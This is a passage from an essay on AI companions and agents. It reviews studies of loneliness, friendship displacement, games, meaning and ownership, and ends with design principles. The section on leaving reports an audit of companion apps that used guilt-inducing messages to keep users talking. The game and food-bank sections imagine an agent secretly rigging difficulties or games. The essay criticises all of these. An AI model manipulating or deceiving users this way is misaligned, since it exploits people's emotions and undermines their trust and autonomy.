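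But evolution has no interests, whereas a company does and may have chosen the companion's manner for the revenue it brings in. Upbringing is a closer comparison, since parents have aims for their children. But most parents want their children to have friends partly for the children's own sake, and they lose control as the children grow up. People can also reject what shaped them, for example by dropping the friends their parents picked, but developers could retrain a companion that began to depart from its objective.

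A company can also keep adjusting a companion after seeing how its behaviour affects revenue. The objective is then a continuing condition on the companion's attention as well as a cause of it, and Wolf and Pettit tell us to examine such conditions. Nothing comparable happens in most friendships. If a man could alter his sister's affection for her friends every month, according to how much money each friendship made him, her friends would have good reason to object, even if she knew nothing about it.

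A paid carer is probably a better comparison than evolution. An agency pays her to visit an elderly man and may replace her if he complains. She may still become fond of him, and he might find this out if she visited on her day off, or told him something unwelcome at the risk of losing her job. An AI companion has no days off, but it could tell Mara to close the app and ring her friend. If the company kept that behaviour after learning that it reduced subscriptions, Mara would have some evidence that the companion's attention did not simply serve the company, but still none that the companion was conscious.

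## Judging whether AI companions add to friendship or displace it

Even if no AI companion can be a friend, using one could leave Mara with more or less human friendship than she had before. She might rehearse a hard conversation with it and then ring her friend, or she might talk to it until midnight and not ring at all. Teenagers seem to do both. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 18% used AI companions to practise social interactions and a third had chosen a companion over a person for a serious conversation.

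Many people are in Mara's position. In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Gault (2026) reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% said they had an AI companion, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Only about 7% lacked such a friendship, so at least 26% must have had both, which is nearly four in five of those with a companion. Most companion users were therefore not making up for having no friends at all. Those who used AI as a friend did report more loneliness, but we can't tell from a single survey whether they were already lonelier when they started.

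Adults do this too. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 adults, taken before a trial in Britain. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Mara's scheduling agent could likewise become her companion without anyone planning it.

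### Companions against word games, diaries and strangers

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. After 21 days, among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

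With fewer than 80 people in each group, a trial like this will usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. It is therefore evidence against a large effect, good or bad, but not against a modest one.

The groups did differ in how much they wanted company. On a five-point scale, the Replika group averaged 1.95 after a week and the word-game group 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks but had disappeared by the end. Guingrich and Graziano describe this desire for company as a desire to connect with other people, which would be encouraging. But the questions only asked whether participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company, so someone could say yes with Replika in mind.

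Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had helped their relationships more. By the last day the correlation was 0.71, yet these participants' social health scores had changed no more than those of other participants. A company that asked users whether a companion had improved their friendships might get positive answers even if their friendships had not improved.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe a larger trial from OpenAI and MIT, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Both changes were tiny, with a coefficient of −0.02, and they might have happened without the chatbot, since everyone in the trial used it. People who talked to it for longer were slightly lonelier, socialized slightly less and depended on it slightly more. But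 participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so this result is only a correlation, and lonelier people may have chosen to talk for longer.

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes a University of British Columbia trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, had expected the chatbot to help about as much as the stranger.

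The result is striking because the other student was not chosen for kindness or shared interests, whereas the researchers had designed the chatbot to be an ideal supportive friend. De Freitas points out, however, that the students had briefly met their partners face to face, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also become someone to have lunch with. If that possibility was what helped, a better-written chatbot would still not help as much.

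Some studies find benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and three colleagues, includes a week-long study in which people rated their loneliness before and after daily chats. The average rating was 36.64 before a chat and fell by an estimated 7.61 points, a bigger drop than people had predicted. In a later review, De Freitas says that a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube videos did and about as much as talking to a human stranger, but that the relief did not build up from one session to the next.

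He also describes a six-week trial in which a companion designed for wellbeing made university students less lonely and more connected to their university. The comparison group received no app, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the companion itself rather than from having something supportive to do every day.

### Varying how warm the chatbot is

A companion's makers also have to decide how much it should behave like a friend. Kirk and colleagues tested this by adding a fixed pattern to a language model's internal activity, which they could strengthen, weaken or reverse. At one extreme the model joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had its own experiences, while at the other it was formal and distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 participants to one of five versions and had them talk with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

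At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth conversation the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. People never found the warm versions more helpful.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month, users of the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and by the end of the study they were about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. They came to feel less understood by the chatbot.

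None of this made a detectable difference to their health. Warm and cold versions had the same effect on emotional health. Social health, which combined loneliness with social connection, was 0.04 standard deviations better with the warm versions, with a plausible range of −0.02 to 0.10. This trial can therefore rule out much smaller effects than Guingrich and Graziano's could. But because this comparison was only between chatbots, it would not have revealed any benefit or harm that every version produced equally.

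The subject of conversation mattered slightly. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some people to discuss personal matters and others to discuss British politics. Emotional health ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse in the personal group than in the political group. A comparison with people in a separate study who used the chatbot only once suggests that the personal talk did no harm and the political talk did some good, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

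In one of the more alarming findings, Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they grew sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. But the study sorted people into four groups by whether each of these two feelings rose or fell, so if both had changed at random, about 25% would have landed in that group. Comparing versions of the chatbot gives better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version rather than a cold one, about one more showed this pattern.

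A moderately warm version produced the most engagement and attachment, while the warmest put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that moderate level. Developers often train models on people's reactions to single conversations, when warmth is most appealing. A company could therefore unintentionally build the version that people get most attached to.

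### Following users for a year

We can learn little from trials this short about habits that take a year to form. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. They looked for effects of AI companionship on loneliness, and the reverse.

Folk and Dunn's answer depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict a loss of connection. So there is decent evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots and weaker evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. They call their analyses exploratory and urge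 caution. Folk told 404 Media that he would not call the pattern a "spiral", because something else in people's lives could be making them both lonelier and keener on chatbots.

Users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, show a similar pattern. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 of them in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025). Those who used the app mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing, and people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use it that way. Yet people who used it more intensively, for any purpose, had higher wellbeing on average. Measuring only hours of use would have missed the lower wellbeing among those who mainly wanted companionship.

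The same group then surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). At the follow-up, those more involved with their companions spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The researchers conclude that heavy users fare worse mainly because of reduced human contact.

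Their figures support a weaker claim. For intensity of use, the association mediated by human contact is −0.02 and the remaining association is −0.06, so contact accounts for about a quarter of the total. The remaining association was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for contact, but that only means they could not distinguish it from zero.

The order of events is also uncertain, because the researchers asked about in-person contact only at the follow-up. If a man moved to a new city, saw fewer people and then started talking to an AI companion every night, he would fit the pattern even though the companion hadn't displaced anyone.

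### Why the results disagree

The studies look less contradictory once we compare what each one set the companion against.

| Study | Compared with | When people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | The same person before the chat | Just after each chat | Less lonely |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | During and after three weeks | No clear difference |
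| UBC News | A fellow student, or a journal | After two weeks | No better than the journal, worse than the student |
| Kirk and colleagues | Colder versions of the chatbot | After a month | No clear difference |
| Folk and Dunn | People whose use changed less | Over 12 months | Lonelier on one measure only |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | Users who were less involved | After about a year | Lower wellbeing |

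A chat could make Mara feel better at ten o'clock, have no effect on her loneliness by the end of the month, and be worse than ringing somebody. These results would not contradict each other. In the 404 Media interview, Folk compared chatbots to junk food, which is enjoyable at the time but may not be nourishing.

The amount of use differs too. Guingrich and Graziano required three and a half hours of chat over three weeks, and the OpenAI and MIT trial required less than two and a half hours over four. Few people would have to give up time with friends to fit that in. These trials can test whether talking to a companion changes how people feel, but they hardly test displacement, which would require hours of use a day, or at least use at times when people might otherwise have talked to a friend.

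Surveys reach heavy users but can't separate the effect of the companion from the reasons people wanted one. Mara will probably talk to hers more in the month when her friend's mother is dying, and she will probably feel worse that month. Trials avoid this problem by assigning people at random, but people who have to be paid to talk to a companion may not tell us much about people who can't stop. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 22% of the Replika group were still using it or had carried on for a while, compared with 62% of the word-game group.

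### What companions do when people try to leave

A companion that added to Mara's friendships would have to let her leave to see her friends. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion apps, all of which used emotionally manipulative messages when people tried to end a conversation. One companion replied, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another described grabbing the user's wrist. In an experiment with people from the general population, messages like these kept participants talking longer.

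De Freitas thinks the apps have an incentive to do this because most of them make money from engagement. The audit can't show that any company asked for such messages, and a model might have learned them from romantic fiction. But the experiment makes intent less important, because if guilt keeps people in the app, a company that chooses versions by how long users stay will tend to end up with a companion that makes them feel guilty.

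De Freitas also suggests that a companion could displace friendship by acting hurt or abandoned, which draws on people's wish to look after others. The trials did not examine this possibility. It differs from the usual worry that a companion will satisfy the need for company so well that users stop seeking it elsewhere. On a bad night, Mara might stay up reassuring software that says it will miss her, and have less patience for the friend who actually needs reassurance. De Freitas predicts that people who feel responsible for their companions will withdraw more from human company, even after accounting for attachment, but nobody has yet tested this.

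### Whether the source of the words matters

The chatbot may have done worse than a fellow student partly because its users knew it was a chatbot. The German experiment with invented students and the ratings of supportive messages suggested that people respond less warmly to the same words when they think an AI wrote them.

We can't tell from this how much of the difference between the chatbot and the student came from believing that the partner was human. An experimenter could find out by having some students text a chatbot they believed was a student. If they became less lonely, that belief would be enough, at least for two weeks.

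Companion users know they are talking to software, but their beliefs about whether it is conscious can change. After a month with Kirk and colleagues' warm versions, people rated AI 11 points higher on a 100-point scale for how conscious it seemed than people who had used the cold versions. Their belief that AI really is conscious was also about 5 points stronger. A single conversation had no such lasting effect on that belief. If care comforts people more when they believe someone is behind it, companies have a commercial reason to encourage the belief, whether or not it is true.

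### Feeling less lonely and having a friend

Nearly all these studies measure loneliness, wellbeing or time spent with people, each of which can change independently of friendship. On the loneliness questionnaire that Guingrich and Graziano used, people rate how often they feel that "There is no one I can turn to." Mara might answer "never" because she turns to her AI companion every night. Her score would improve even if she had not seen a friend since March.

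People who use AI companions regularly might well count the companion when asked how much support they have. De Freitas reports a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. If users do count the companion, their answers no longer measure only the support they get from other people.

Time spent with others is a better guide to displacement, but as with Mara's half-hour drinks, time together doesn't necessarily mean friendship. A student who texted a stranger for two weeks became less lonely, which is a benefit but doesn't show that the two became friends. The researchers would need to know whether the pair kept in touch, and whether either would turn up if the other were ill.

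The studies also provide very little evidence about the friends of people who use AI companions. As Zhang and colleagues point out, when someone turns from a friend to a companion, the friend loses company too. A student who chats with software instead of texting another student may ease their own loneliness, but not the other student's.

Suppose Mara tells her AI companion how worried she is about her friend. She might feel much better and go to bed without ringing the friend, or the conversation might give her the courage to ring. Her loneliness might fall by the same amount either way, so a researcher would have to ask the friend to find out which happened.

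## When the system can remove every obstacle: play, effort and meaningful projects

An AI companion could take the place of Mara's friends, and a capable agent could do things she would otherwise have to work at herself. The chess program on her phone can beat any human player, and her agent may soon plan the food bank's deliveries better than she can. It isn't obvious what happens to a game or a project once everyone involved knows there is an easier way.

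### What makes Thursday evening a game

The best-known definition of a game comes from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defended it at length in his book *The Grasshopper* (1978). Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, had already set out its four parts:

- A goal that people can describe without mentioning the game. Suits calls it the pre-lusory goal, from *ludus*, the Latin for game. In chess, it is a position in which the opponent's king is under attack and can't escape. (Chess fits this part awkwardly, because nobody can say what counts as an attack without the rules for moving the pieces.)
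- Permitted means of reaching the goal. Mara may move one piece each turn, but she may not pocket her neighbour's queen while he makes the tea.
- Rules that exclude more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. Shooting a boxer would keep him down for a count of ten, but it would not win the match. In Mara's chess, one such rule is that players think up their own moves.
- The lusory attitude, which means accepting the rules just because they make the activity possible. A runner stays off the infield only because there is a rule against crossing it, which in ordinary life would be a poor reason for going the long way round.

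In short, Suits says, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

Suppose Mara's agent sends the engine's best moves to her earpiece. According to Suits, she reaches checkmate but doesn't win, because only a player who keeps to the permitted means can win. If her neighbour, the stronger player, agrees to let her have three hints a game, they have changed the rules, and she can win under the new ones. Suits notes that people learning a hard game often relax its rules in this way. Secret hints, however few, spoil the win because her neighbour never agreed to them.

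Suits also separates three purposes a runner might have: to take part in a race, to win it, and to cross the line first, which a runner can also do by cheating. Mara asked her agent to help her enjoy her chess evenings as much as she used to, so her purpose is closest to taking part. An agent that tried to get her more wins would be serving the wrong purpose.

### Wanting to win for the sake of the struggle

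*Games and the Art of Agency* (Nguyen, 2019) builds on Suits by distinguishing two reasons for playing. Achievement players want to win, either for its own sake or for what winning brings, such as prize money. Striving players temporarily take on the aim of winning because they want the struggle. One person can have both reasons, as when someone plays poker for the money and the fun.

Nguyen used to play racquetball with his wife, for their health and enjoyment. He imagines that a professional offers free lessons to him alone. An achievement player ought to accept, but Nguyen thinks he could sensibly refuse, because the lessons would make the games one-sided and less fun. Although he tries hard to win each game, turning down a chance to win more often makes sense only if winning is not his reason for playing.

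Mara's agent could easily make the mistake that Nguyen avoids. If it saw that she lost most Thursdays, it might offer her a training plan. Within a year she might be beating her neighbour every week and wondering why the evenings had become dull.

Striving play is a clear case of indirect pursuit, and it works only if players stop thinking about why they are playing. Nguyen tells of a ten-year-old who was thrashing his father at Monopoly. Whenever the father was about to go bankrupt, the boy gave him money so as to bankrupt him again. If players want the struggle, the boy's reasoning is sound, but an adult who played like this could never be wholeheartedly absorbed in the game. Sidgwick had noticed that a player needs to want to win, and Nguyen explains what goes wrong when the player keeps the further purpose in mind.

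Camp, a philosopher commenting on Nguyen, notes that hobbies such as knitting often work in much the same way. Mara's agent, however, keeps tracking the further purpose all evening. If it aimed to prolong her enjoyment and quietly helped whichever player was losing, it would do what the boy did. Suggesting before the game that her neighbour start without a rook would do much less harm.

How hard the game should be depends on why games are worth playing. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks their main value is achievement, which grows with difficulty. In *Defending Games*, Nguyen replies that this cannot explain the variety of games people play, and that the beauty of the player's own activity matters at least as much. Many players love the moment when their abilities are only just enough for the problem. An agent that followed Hurka would keep finding Mara stronger opponents, while one that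 followed Nguyen would probably leave her with the neighbour. Nguyen's view seems to fit what she asked for better.

### When help is one word away

On Suits's account, an obstacle can still be part of a game when there is an easier way to reach the goal. Games require unnecessary obstacles, and an obstacle is unnecessary only if there is some way around it. Runners have always been able to cut across the infield, and a chess engine is another shortcut that players agree not to take.

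The history of chess mostly supports this. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and people went on playing. Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022. Many of them joined because of lockdowns and a popular television drama, and not all members are active players. The figure therefore doesn't show that engines made chess more attractive, but it is hard to believe that they ruined the game.

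DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Lee retired three years later, telling the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. But when Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves, they found that professionals made better and more novel decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Nguyen's distinction may help explain the difference, because a player who wants to be the best at Go has lost that chance, while one who wants a good struggle can still find one. One champion's retirement is weak evidence for this, though.

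With engines, players do have to trust each other more, because nobody can see an earpiece the way a stadium can see a runner cut across the infield. If Mara's neighbour began to suspect her of using an engine, he would enjoy his evenings less, even if she never had.

People also meet difficulties that they did not choose as part of a game. Suppose Mara packs boxes at the food bank on a Saturday, and consider three versions of the morning:

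| | What is going on | What she would say on learning the facts |
|---|---|---|
| A freely accepted rule | A machine could pack the boxes, and the volunteers know this but like doing it by hand | Nothing, because she knows them already |
| A secret difficulty | A machine could pack the boxes, but her agent has arranged to leave it off so that she will feel useful | That the agent made a fool of her |
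| A real need | The food bank has no machine and is two people short | That she was right to come |

The secret difficulty is the worst of these because it is neither a game nor a real need. Suits defines the lusory attitude as a *knowing* acceptance of the rules, and Mara has not knowingly accepted any. She thinks families will go without food if she stays in bed. She may feel just as purposeful as she would if the food bank really were short of people, so a score of that feeling would not reveal the problem.

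Parents do something similar when they let a child struggle with a shoelace, and few people would call them manipulative. But the child usually knows that the parent could tie it, and the struggle teaches a skill the child will need. Mara could give her agent permission to hold back by telling it in advance to leave her crosswords alone unless she asks. She would then know why it was silent, and she would have chosen the difficulty herself.

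### Life after every problem is solved

In *The Grasshopper*, Suits took this idea to its limit by imagining a utopia where people can have whatever they need at once, so nobody has to work. He argued that only games would be left. A man who built houses there because he liked carpentry would be playing a game, since he could have had a house just by asking. The book's hero, the Grasshopper, considers such play the ideal of existence. But he also dreams that he persuades people, one by one, that everything they do is really a game, and that each of them vanishes once persuaded. By the end he concedes that most people could not think life worth living unless they believed they were doing something useful.

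In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks the same question about a world with superintelligent AI. He calls this world "post-instrumental", meaning that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom compares necessary tasks to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. He wonders whether people without such tasks would become contented "pleasure blobs".

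Bostrom's first answer is artificial purpose. People can set themselves goals that limit how they may be reached, as golfers do. A machine could put the ball in the hole, but it couldn't achieve a golfer's goal of getting it there herself, with a club. He allows that such purposes may seem fake, since nobody needs the ball to be in the hole.

He therefore looks for purposes that would remain without anyone inventing them. If Ann cares about what Bob wants, and Bob wants Ann to do something herself, Ann has a real reason to do it, and no machine can do it for her. Bostrom admits that this bare version is "a bit hokey", but he thinks subtler ones are common. For instance, robots can't keep up a family's traditions on its behalf. He also expects that quieter reasons, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, would become easier to notice once urgent needs were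 gone.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* finds some of these answers gimmicky, particularly a scheme in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The reviewer also doubts that sport would survive. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could tell a weightlifter exactly what she would lift in two years, and competitions would reward whoever never missed a session. This is a good objection to weightlifting as a contest, but it has less force against striving play, since a hiker can know that she will reach the top and still enjoy the climb. Chess is somewhere in between, because Mara would probably not finish a game if she knew the result beforehand.

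The review is more receptive to Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where machines cannot rescue anyone. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would die. The reviewer asks what should happen if the climber changed her mind at the bottom and called for help. The example shows that giving up access to help is much harder than declining help that is still available. Mara can leave her phone in a drawer on Thursdays, but if she collapsed, she would want her neighbour to open the drawer.

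Chosen obstacles do seem not to be enough for a whole life. Agatonović (2025), writing about Bostrom's book, points out that people have traditionally realized themselves through work. Suits has a partial reply, that games bring out abilities nothing else calls for. A good golf swing, for example, is useful only on a golf course. But a golfer only develops her abilities, while a carpenter also houses a family.

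The objection is weaker when games are only one part of a life. Mara's chess evenings don't have to justify her existence. They also give her a real purpose of the kind Bostrom describes, one that nobody had to contrive, because her neighbour wants to play against her in particular. If he only wanted a strong opponent, he could use his own chess engine.

### Meaning as something to find or to feel

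Mara also asked for her life to have more purpose. In a preface to *Man's Search for Meaning*, Viktor Frankl, the Austrian psychiatrist who survived Nazi concentration camps, wrote that people cannot pursue success or happiness directly, and that both must follow from dedication to a cause or to another person. Writers often cite him as saying the same about meaning, but he thought people should look for it, and look in the world rather than in their own minds. Mara can follow this advice by asking what needs doing in her town and who might need her, which will probably work better than asking how meaningful her Saturday felt.

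Susan Wolf's account of meaning fits this advice. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she argues that people's lives are meaningful when they are actively engaged with things worth caring about. A doctor who saves lives but is bored and detached lacks the engagement. Someone who devotes her life to copying out *War and Peace* by hand may be passionately engaged, but the activity isn't worth caring about.

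On Wolf's account, an agent can honestly help Mara either by telling her about worthwhile things she might come to love or by freeing her time for something she already loves. The account also implies that automation threatens some projects more than others. If the point of packing boxes is to feed people, and a machine feeds more of them, then Mara's packing has lost much of its point, though the other volunteers may still be glad of her company. If she sings in a choir, she loses very little when a machine sings better, because the point is the singing itself.

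Some evidence suggests that looking for meaning is different from having it. Michael Steger and colleagues (2006) developed a questionnaire that measures the two separately. People who feel that their lives have meaning tend to be more satisfied with life, while in American samples people who are searching for meaning tend to report more distress. When Steger and others compared young adults in the United States and Japan, those who searched more reported less meaning in the United States but more in Japan. The link between valuing happiness and wellbeing varied by country in a similar way. These are correlations, and people have an obvious reason to search for what they lack, so the findings don't justify Mara's agent discouraging her from searching.

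A feeling of meaning is also easy to manufacture. *Against frictionless AI* (Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, 2026) cites research in which people saw more purpose and meaning in objectively meaningless tasks when the tasks took more effort, and takes this as evidence that effort is valuable. But the finding should also worry anyone who wants an agent to raise a person's meaning score, because the agent could raise Mara's score by making her forms longer. On Wolf's account, this would add no meaning to her life.

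### What people lose when AI does the work

In the most relevant experiment, *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 American adults to write at least 100 words about the past year. Half then wrote three personal goals themselves. The other half retyped, word for word, three goals that a language model had drafted from their reflections.

The model's goals were better by the usual standards, such as being specific and measurable, but people cared less about them. On a seven-point scale, ownership, the sense that the goals were theirs, averaged 6.22 for people who wrote their own and 4.19 for people who received the model's. Commitment averaged 6.05 and 4.53 respectively. Two weeks later, 73% of those who wrote their own goals said they had acted on at least two of them, against 47% of the others. Those who wrote their own goals also remembered them better, although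 the model's goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember. The loss of ownership was greatest among people with little confidence in their abilities, who may be the most likely to ask for help.

Chi and colleagues attribute these differences to authorship. Another explanation is that the model often chose the wrong goals. It had only a short reflection on the past to work from, and people were much less likely to agree that its goals reflected what they truly wanted. Someone given a stranger's handwritten goals might have felt just as unmoved. The experiment can't separate these explanations. An agent with years of information about Mara would choose better goals, but it still might not choose as well as she could, since people often find out what they want by trying to write it down.

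Creative work shows a similar pattern. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone and another the next day with ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working with it. Some could only approve or reject what the AI produced, some devised and outlined the story before the AI drafted it, and the rest worked with the AI throughout.

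Students who could only approve or reject were less satisfied than the others and expressed less pride in their stories, though total writing times were similar in all three groups. One felt "super removed" from the story. But when Hosanagar and Ahn adjusted for how each student had felt about writing alone, the differences in satisfaction with the process were no longer clear. They also barred students in this group from offering any ideas, a restriction few people would accept at home, and used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old. Better software would improve the stories, but it might not make people prouder of approving them.

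People may not feel that work is fully theirs even when they make the decisions. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) describes a professional task in which AI improved the quality of people's preparation without making it feel any easier than it did to a comparison group. Participants could steer the work, but they did not feel that the result was fully theirs. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), by contrast, AI help reduced the effort of writing by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. Ownership fell too, and adapting the AI to the writer restored only some of it. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) found that whether people admit to using AI depends more on what colleagues and friends think of it than on how much ownership they feel, so designers can't use such admissions to measure ownership.

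Help with one task can also affect how people feel about the next. Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with more than 3,500 people, who did jobs such as drafting emails and writing a performance review (Fortune, 2025). When people moved from a task with AI to a different one without it, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20% (*Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*). People who worked alone throughout stayed about the same. Those who had used AI felt more in control once they were working alone again, so a lack of control can't explain their boredom. Perhaps unaided work seemed dull by comparison. If that carries over to leisure, Mara might find her own moves tedious after an evening of playing the engine's.

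Some people also give up sooner after using AI. In one of the experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading-comprehension problems. Those who had used AI on earlier problems lost access to it for the last three. They solved 76% of those three, compared with 89% in the control group, and skipped more. Earlier experiments in the paper had similar results with mathematics. Each experiment lasted a single session, so we can't tell from them whether a year with an agent would make Mara less persistent.

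People seem to want a partner that leaves them something to do. In the game described in *Human–AI collaboration*, people generally liked their AI partners less when there was a large gap in performance between them, and they minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it. A partner's productivity was a poor predictor of how much people liked it.

Harder isn't always better, though. Zohar and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which moderate effort adds meaning and too much overwhelms people. They also address the objection that their argument would condemn washing machines. They answer that washing machines remove tedious work that teaches people little, whereas AI can also remove the thinking through which people learn and come to feel that something is theirs. This seems right about many uses of AI, but it doesn't set AI apart as sharply as they suggest, because an agent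 that fills in the food bank's volunteer form is also removing tedious work that teaches people little.

They think the stage of life matters too. Someone who has already learned to persevere can use AI to save time, while a teenager may skip the struggle that would have taught her how. Results from Chi and colleagues suggest that confidence may matter as well as age, and an agent could make a serious mistake by giving the most complete help to the people who seem least confident.

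An AI system can help with goals in a less intrusive way. Chi and colleagues describe work by Schimpf and others on chatbots that offer guidance and feedback while people formulate their own goals. The goals improved, but people were no more committed to them. In another of Schimpf's studies, people made more progress over two weeks with an AI coach than with no support, but no more than after answering a matched set of written questions. If Mara wants more purpose, her agent could start by giving her the questions and letting her write the answers.

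## Designing for the conditions of a good instead of the good itself

Questions that help Mara write her own goals are conditions of a good, as are a free evening and a friend's phone number. The questions make her more likely to find a purpose, but she still has to find it herself. An agent that worked only on such conditions would avoid much of the damage that comes from pursuing a good on her behalf. It would also promise less, since some people stay lonely even when they have free evenings.

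It isn't always obvious whether a system is providing the conditions for a good or aiming at the good itself. Keeping Mara's Tuesday free and booking her a table for Tuesday both influence how she spends her week, and a single act of help can look the same under either approach.

### Help that leaves the outcome open

In *Free to Optimize*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a powerful AI that predicts you will earn $999,750 on your own. It wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250. On one view, the AI contributed 0.025% of the money and you earned the rest. On another, your efforts made no difference, because the AI would have given you the whole million if you had done nothing. Now suppose the AI gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do, and you earn $999,750 on top. This AI gives far more, but every dollar you earn makes you a dollar richer. The essay presents both views, and Yudkowsky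 seems to favour the second, on which the more generous AI interfered less.

The same contrast could arise with Mara's friendships. One agent might book enough evenings with friends to bring her total to four a month, while another always books exactly one.

| Evenings Mara arranges herself | Total if the agent tops her up to four | Total if the agent always books one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
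| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

In a month when Mara arranges three evenings, both agents book one dinner, so the dinner alone doesn't show which agent she has. But the first agent would have given her four evenings even if she had arranged none herself. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that what matters is what the AI would have done if the person had put in more or less effort. A designer can check this by running the agent on invented months in which Mara arranges more or fewer evenings.

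Yudkowsky also worries that people stop trying when they expect a rescue, as some children of very rich parents do. He rejects helping people while pretending no help will come, because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe they do.

He suggests that a powerful helper could improve the rules people live under and then leave individual lives alone. The idea comes from law, where courts follow precedent partly so that people can predict how judges will rule and plan accordingly. Gravity is similarly dependable. People can't get an exception to it by asking, but those who understand it can build aeroplanes. Mara can plan around a fixed rule, such as her agent never booking anything on a Tuesday, but she can't plan if the agent rearranges her week every night.

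Another commenter feared that rules good enough to work would be too complicated for people to follow. Yudkowsky replied that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them. He admitted that modern legal systems do badly at this, since no one can know all the regulations. An agent with 400 settings would also fail, because no one could know all the settings.

### Seven design principles

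1. Provide time, skills and introductions, then step back. This protects goods that depend on a person's own motive, because Mara still does the caring. In the University of British Columbia trial, the students who became less lonely had received little more than a partner and a reason to text. An introduction can go wrong if the agent makes it, though. Willison (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, on colleagues who connect ChatGPT to Slack, a workplace chat program. People there dislike requests for help from a coworker's ChatGPT, even when they would happily do the same work if the coworker asked. This is only an anecdote, but OpenAI's staff presumably like AI more than most people do. Mara's agent should therefore tell her that a neighbour also sings, and let her knock on the door. That will not help someone who is too shy to knock.

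2. Schedule loosely. A fixed time can make leisure feel like a duty, and students in the coffee-break study enjoyed their break more when they had planned it only roughly. People were doing this long before software, with standing invitations to drop in on Sunday afternoons. It fails when nobody drops in. Two busy friends who agree to meet "sometime in March" may still not have met by June, and they would do better with an appointment.

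3. Act on request. An agent that waits for Mara to ask leaves her the small acts, such as remembering a birthday, that show she cares. A reference librarian works this way, as most chatbots did before agents like Dots began acting on their own initiative. The nearest evidence is the study of coding assistants, and programming is a long way from friendship. Requests can also mislead. Mara may ask for a message that she ought to write herself, while someone who is depressed may ask for nothing.

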